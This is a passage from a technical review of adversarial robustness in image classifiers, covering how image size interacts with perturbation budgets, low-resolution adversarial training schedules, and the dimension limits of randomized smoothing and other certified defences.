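Enlarging the test images appears to raise robustness by 1.7 points in L∞, 9.2 in L2 and 11.6 in L1. However, the L2 budget stayed at 2, and it would have to rise to 2.86 to allow the same change per pixel when spread evenly over the larger image. When Singh and colleagues scaled the budget this way for other networks, L2 robustness improved only marginally, so most of the 9.2 points probably came from the fixed budget making the attack weaker.

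Scaling the budget isn't neutral either. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can turn four pixel values from black to full brightness, while one with a budget of 2.86 can turn eight. Singh and colleagues note that the scaled attack is therefore stronger in this respect.

The norms can rank two image sizes in opposite orders by robustness. On the food photographs, 90% of attacks on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 succeeded within an L2 distance of 1.97 at 64 pixels and 5.22 at 400 pixels. As a typical change per pixel value, these distances are 4.5/255 and 1.9/255. An attacker with an L2 limit of 3 would therefore fool the 64-pixel network on more than 90% of the images it normally gets right, but would fool the 400-pixel network less often. If the typical change were limited to 3/255 instead, only the 400-pixel network would be fooled on more than 90% of those images.

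The two rankings conflict whenever a network withstands a smaller change per pixel value on larger images, but that change shrinks by a smaller factor than the side length grows.

A budget based on how visible the change is at each pixel, such as L∞ or scaled L2, is usually better for comparing image sizes. A fixed L2 budget can make a network seem more robust simply because it has more inputs.

### Starting on small images

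Since most of the computation in training depends on image size, a network can be trained mostly on small images and then finished on large ones. Wang and colleagues did this with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a unit called a token. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image gives 196 tokens and a 112×112 image gives only 49.

Their standard schedule for ImageNet has a first stage of 200 epochs at 112 pixels with K = 1, followed by 20 epochs at 224 pixels with K = 3. They varied the image size in the first stage, and also tried hiding patches of full-size images instead of shrinking them. All the networks finished with the same 20-epoch final stage. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

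| Images in the long stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | 1 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 px | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 px | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 px | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| 224 px, one block of patches kept, 75% hidden | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| 224 px, 75% of patches hidden at random | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Starting training at 112 pixels reduced robust accuracy by only 2 points. For the same number of tokens, a low-resolution version of the whole image was more useful than a high-resolution crop of a quarter of it.

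Wang and colleagues say that moving to 112 pixels cuts total computation by 75%, but that figure seems to cover only the long stage. They say the final stage takes about 60% as much computation as the long stage at 112 pixels. On that basis, the whole schedule needs about 65% less computation than its full-size equivalent.

The final stage of full-size training was essential. Before it, the network trained at 112 pixels had 39.3% robust accuracy. Twenty epochs at 224 pixels raised this to 50.6% with K = 1 and 52.5% with K = 3, so the stronger attack accounts for only about 2 of the 13 points gained. Using the same extra computation for more small-image training gave much worse results, so the change of image size mattered. But if Wang and colleagues measured the 39.3% at 224 pixels, part of the gain came from adapting the network to a size it had not been trained on.

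In one comparison, using the computation freed by small images to train a larger network worked about as well as using it to train on larger images. A transformer with about 3.5 times as many parameters, trained on the same schedule starting at 112 pixels, reached 54.7%. The smaller network reached 54.5% when trained at 224 pixels throughout, which takes close to the same total computation.

### Training on captioned web images

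Starting training on small images saved enough computation to make much larger datasets practical. For the largest runs, Wang and colleagues used web images with captions instead of class labels. A frozen CLIP text encoder turned each caption into a vector. During training, the attack changed each image to move its vector away from its caption's vector, and the weight update moved the two closer together. The trained image encoder could then be used to classify a photograph by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names.

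This work extends adversarial training to vision-language encoders, attacking only the images. The size of the text encoder made almost no difference to robust accuracy, which stayed between 62.2% and 62.3% across three sizes.

Wang and colleagues' largest transformer has about a billion parameters. They trained it on 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 pixels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0%, about 11 percentage points higher than that of the leading entry in the RobustBench ranking. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

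The record cannot be attributed to the final image size, because the network and dataset were also far larger than before. A much smaller transformer trained on the same web images gives a rough idea of what the last stage added. Its robust accuracy was 68.2% under PGD after the 224-pixel stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack after the 336-pixel stage. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so the last stage probably helped, although the improvement may be partly due to the extra training.

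### How much of the gain comes from image size

Changing only the image size raised robust accuracy by up to about 4 points in these ImageNet experiments. The next table shows the gains from other changes at fixed image sizes. The attacks differ between rows, so only the gain within each row is meaningful.

| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILU instead of ReLU | ResNet-50 | 33.0% | 42.3% |
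| Three times as many layers | ResNet with SILU | 42.3% | 46.0% |
| A trained network as the starting point, stronger image augmentation and 300 epochs instead of 50 | Small ConvNeXt | 37.6% | 49.5% |
| About 13 million images instead of 1.3 million, same number of training samples | Large transformer | 54.7% | 56.1% |
| 400 million web images and a longer schedule | Large transformer | 54.7% | 62.2% |

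Better training alone added 11.9 points for the small ConvNeXt, compared with 1.3 points from enlarging its test images. For about the same amount of computation, tripling the depth of ResNet-50 added 3.7 points, while increasing the image size from 224 to 380 pixels added 1.8.

Xie, Tan and colleagues also tripled the network's depth, quadrupled its width and used 380-pixel images, all together. Separately, these changes added 3.7, 2.8 and 1.8 points, a total of 8.3. Together they added 8.9. With ReLUs, the separate gains totalled 14.0 points and the combined gain was 13.3. In both cases the separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain, so image size accounts for roughly 20% to 30% of it.

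The effect of image size is harder to isolate in some families of networks. The larger versions of EfficientNet are deeper and wider and also take larger images. Xie, Tan and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 37.6% to 57.0% by moving from the smallest standard version to the largest, but this doesn't show how much image size contributed. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) kept all images at 224×224 and still found EfficientNets more robust than most other designs, so the family's advantage does not depend on larger images.

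Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, studied adversarial training on ImageNet with synthetic images, which had brought only limited improvements in earlier work. As they scaled up the data and the networks, the loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted to the attacks used in training. They propose training strategies to reduce these problems.

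In another comparison, at a budget of 8/255, Singh and colleagues took a large ConvNeXt adversarially trained on ImageNet and retrained it for smaller datasets, each at its usual image size.

| Dataset | Image width | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 224 | 1,000 | 71.7% | 33.2% |
| Flowers-102 | 224 | 102 | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 74.8% | 34.2% |
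| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 93.6% | 58.2% |

Robust accuracy differs by more than 20 points between datasets with the same image size, but it is almost the same on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, even though ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels. Flowers-102 and CIFAR-100 have nearly the same number of classes, and robust accuracy is much higher on Flowers-102, which has larger images. However, the reason may be that flowers are easier to tell apart than the mixed objects in CIFAR-100.

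## Certified defences and image size

An adversarially trained network might still fail against a stronger attack. Certified defences rule out such failures for changes within a certified radius. The main certified defence for large photographs is randomized smoothing. Its standard guarantee covers L2 changes, and converting that guarantee to L∞ makes it weaker as image size increases.

### Voting over noisy copies

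Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise in each pixel value is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 norm below

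R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's label. R is the certified radius. Here p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ: for example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 5% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. If "dog" received all of the remaining 10%, R would be 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

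The proof looks for the classifier f that fits these probabilities and loses votes fastest as the image changes. With two labels, this worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ, and the probability of "cat" falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a change of norm 0.5 can lower the top class's probability from 90% to 61%, and a change of norm 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the vote is tied. No larger radius can be certified without knowing more about f than the probabilities of the top two classes. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, still calls this the best-performing form of certificate for smoothing.

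Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They guess the top label from 100 noisy copies of the image, then count how often that label appears among 100,000 new copies. From this count they calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Using this limit as p_A and setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit is 0.99993 and R is only about 3.8σ. A large radius therefore requires strong noise, which also makes the image harder to recognise.

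Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Labelling an ImageNet image without certifying it took 0.15 seconds, using 100 copies. With so few copies, the classifier abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain with a perturbation no larger than R.

### Converting the radius to L∞

The formula for the L2 radius R doesn't contain d, the number of pixel values, but the L∞ radius derived from R shrinks as d grows. A change of ε to every pixel value has an L2 norm of ε√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√d.

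| | √d | L∞ guarantee from an L2 radius of 1 | Usual L∞ budget | L2 radius needed to cover that budget | Smallest σ that could certify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 9.1/255 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR | 55.4 | 4.6/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 224 px | 388 | 0.66/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. If f gave the top label to 99% of the copies, σ would have to be about 2.6 to cover the ImageNet budget, while the whole range from black to full brightness is 1.

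### Limits for other kinds of noise

Three papers from 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could give better L∞ guarantees. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent in each pixel value, with variance σ². Their proof uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values. An attacker who raises each value by ε shifts the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A change of roughly σ/√d per pixel value is therefore enough to alter the vote. In general, the largest Lp radius that p_A and p_B can guarantee is at most

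σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For L∞, 1/p is 0 and the limit falls as 1/√d. For L2, the power of d is 0, so the limit doesn't depend on image size. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the L∞ limit is 1.12/√d, compared with 0.64/√d from normal noise. Changing the shape of the noise could therefore improve this guarantee by at most a factor of 1.75. Uniform noise between −b and b does worse than normal noise, with an L∞ radius below 2b/d.

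*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calculates how strong the noise must be for any noise distribution, including those correlated between pixels. It fixes the Lp radius and the gap between the top two label probabilities, and requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier. For p above 2, the noise variance in at least 99% of the pixel values must then grow at least as fast as d^(1 − 2/p), where d is the number of pixel values.

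To keep the same L∞ guarantee, the variance of the smoothing noise must grow in proportion to d, the number of input dimensions. Moving from 32×32 to 224×224 images therefore requires 49 times the variance, or seven times the standard deviation. Blum and colleagues warn that, as images get larger, the noise must eventually obscure their content. They also show that dividing the L2 radius by √d gives close to the best L∞ guarantee smoothing can provide.

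A requirement for strong noise does not by itself limit accuracy. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, made that link by adding a condition that the smoothing must remain useful. For any two images at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, there must be some base classifier whose label probabilities still differ clearly between them after smoothing. They proved that the certified Lp radius is then at most a constant times

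min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

This limit is 1/√d for L∞ and a constant for L1 and L2. It holds even if the noise distribution varies from image to image, but only for certificates based solely on the label probabilities. Yang, Duan and colleagues suggest getting round it by collecting more information about the base classifier, though one existing method that did this was about 100 times slower. They also leave open whether a new scheme designed for more than two classes could do better.

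### Why larger images can tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues had already argued that the usable noise level grows with image size. They show a hummingbird at 56×56 and 224×224 pixels with the same noise, σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise only in the larger picture.

This is because averaging a b×b block of pixels combines b² independent noise values, which divides their standard deviation by b. A classifier that averages the blocks and passes the result to a small-image network can therefore use noise with standard deviation bσ and get the same votes as that network gets with σ, so its L2 radius is b times as large. Cohen and colleagues prove this for b = 2, and the next table applies it to b = 7.

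| | 32×32 image | 224×224 image, averaged in 7×7 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the added noise | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Standard deviation after averaging | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p_A | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| L2 radius | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| L∞ radius | 2.3/255 | 2.3/255 |

This is consistent with the impossibility results. Kumar and colleagues' L∞ limit is proportional to σ/√d, so it stays the same if σ grows in proportion to √d. Blum and colleagues' theorem requires σ to grow at that rate, and the averaging classifier can tolerate that much noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.75 hides the value of any single pixel, but not the average of 49 pixels that show the same thing.

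Yang, Duan and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to the averaging classifier because it doesn't meet their condition. Two images that differ only in one pixel value, from 0 to 1, are 1 apart in L∞, so their condition requires a useful scheme to keep them distinguishable. The probability of a label can differ between these images by up to 95 percentage points with σ = 0.25, but by at most 22 points with σ = 1.75, and this maximum falls further as images and noise grow. A classifier of photographs rarely needs to tell such images apart, so it can fail the condition without losing accuracy.

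The disagreement is therefore about whether neighbouring pixels repeat the information the classifier needs. If they do, σ can grow with the image's side length, which increases the L2 radius and preserves the L∞ radius. If the class depends on details that averaging removes, σ has to stay small and the L∞ radius shrinks as the image grows.

Photographs seem to fall between these extremes. The next table gives Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

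| L2 radius | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% (σ = 0.50) | 49% (σ = 0.25) |
| 1.0 | 22% (σ = 0.50 or 1.00) | 37% (σ = 0.50) |
| 1.5 | 14% (σ = 1.00) | 29% (σ = 0.50) |

Certified accuracy was higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 at all three L2 radii, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. ImageNet's accuracy at a radius of 2.0 was 19%, close to CIFAR-10's 22% at 1.0. The radius at similar accuracy is therefore about twice as large, whereas averaging would allow a sevenfold increase for enlarged copies of the same pictures. The order reverses in L∞, where these two radii are equivalent to 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3/255 on ImageNet. The number of classes also affects the comparison, so a cleaner test would smooth the same photographs at several sizes.

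### Smoothing two smaller copies

Some methods reduce the dimension before adding noise. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, divide each 2×2 block of pixels along its diagonals. One sub-image keeps the two pixels on one diagonal and the other sub-image keeps the rest, so each has d/2 pixel values. The method adds noise to both, enlarges them to the original size and gives each to its own network. It then picks the label with the highest total probability. If p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for that label, the certified L2 radius is

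R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5 and both probabilities at 0.9, the certified L2 radius is 0.91, which is √2 times the 0.64 from ordinary smoothing. To overturn the combined vote, an attacker must change the two sub-images by amounts whose L2 norms add up to at least s. The smallest such attack changes each sub-image by s/2, for an overall L2 norm of s/√2.

However, each network receives only half the pixels, so its predictions may be less certain. For a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves, this loss exactly cancels the gain. Any benefit therefore depends on how well the networks classify the noisy sub-images.

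Xia and colleagues tested the method with several kinds of training. The table shows certified accuracy when a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, cleans the copies before classification. Each result uses σ = 0.25 or 0.5, whichever was better at that radius.

| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, two copies | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
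| 0 | 83.3% | 85.6% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 52.0% |
| 1.0 | 31.8% | 42.1% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.9% | 29.8% | 24.4% | 28.8% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 21.1% | 0% | 24.4% |

The zeros at radius 2.0 result from the choice of σ. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, ordinary smoothing can't certify a radius above about 1.9, however good the network is. The gains at smaller radii are more informative, although the ImageNet figures come from only 500 photographs.

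Xia and colleagues present their method as a fix for an L2 radius that shrinks as 1/√d. But the formula they cite multiplies 1/√d by a measure of the noise's length, which grows as σ√d, so the two cancel when σ is fixed. Their graph of the decline sets σ to 1/√d, which makes the noise weaker in larger images. Kumar and colleagues found no such decline in the L2 radius. The √2 advantage is the same at every image size, and the L∞ guarantee still contains the factor 1/√d.

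*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a different way to reduce the dimension, which is to remove directions in which the data hardly vary and smooth in the smaller space that remains. An attacker then can't exploit the removed directions. This resembles a defence against the off-manifold attacks that Haldar and colleagues describe.

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep the full image but collect more information, as Yang, Duan and colleagues had suggested. They also measure the label probability under a second noise distribution. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove that this can certify an L2 radius that grows as √d, which would keep the L∞ radius constant.

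### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Better denoising has raised certified accuracy on ImageNet considerably. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports these L2 results:

| L2 radius | Equivalent L∞ radius | Certified accuracy, 2019 | Certified accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 37% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 29% | 56% |

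The 2025 classifier had 79% accuracy at radius 0 but certified no predictions at radius 2.0, which is consistent with a noise level of σ = 0.5. The values in the L∞ column are calculated assuming 224-pixel images.

Denoising before classification resembles the purification defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated, but the certificate doesn't rely on hiding gradients. The theorem holds for any classifier f, so f can include the denoiser, and the vote counts the labels that the denoiser and classifier produce together.

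The proven L∞ guarantees remain small. The leading ImageNet network on RobustBench keeps 59.68% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255, about four times the change at which the 2025 method certifies 56% accuracy. That gap may partly reflect attacks that nobody has found yet and partly how conservative the conversion from L2 is.

For CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 84.3% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison had 69.8% and 29.2%. These figures are not comparable with the L2 results. An L1 budget of 3 lets an attacker change three pixel values from 0 to 1, or all the values in a CIFAR image by only 0.25/255 each.

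The method also calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Its certificates therefore depend on how closely the approximation matches the real network, whereas ordinary smoothing counts the labels the network actually assigns.

### Bounding the outputs layer by layer

Another family of certified defences works directly with L∞ budgets and needs no random noise. These defences start with the range of values each pixel can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculate the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the budget can succeed.

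The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If one neuron outputs a pixel value x and another outputs 1 − x, their sum is always 1, but adding their separate ranges gives anything from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Larger images add more neurons to bound, and a neuron that combines more pixels can have a wider range, for the same reason that gradients grow with √d. More precise methods track some of the ways neurons' outputs depend on each other, but take more computation.

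Training can keep the ranges narrow by restricting the weights, but this limits what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with one such method, in which many filters and weights became exactly zero. Smoothing gave higher certified L2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 at all but the smallest radii, even when it used the same small architecture.

On small images with strong contrast, layer-by-layer methods do much better than smoothing in L∞. They can certify about 94% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3, whereas smoothing would need a σ of at least 2.2 for that budget. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that only smoothing had proved feasible on full-resolution ImageNet, and in 2024 Xia and colleagues still described the other methods as unproven there.

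Shrinking large photographs before classifying them could make certified defences more practical. Averaging blocks of pixels preserves L∞ robustness, so a certificate for the small-image network would also cover the original photograph at the same perturbation budget.
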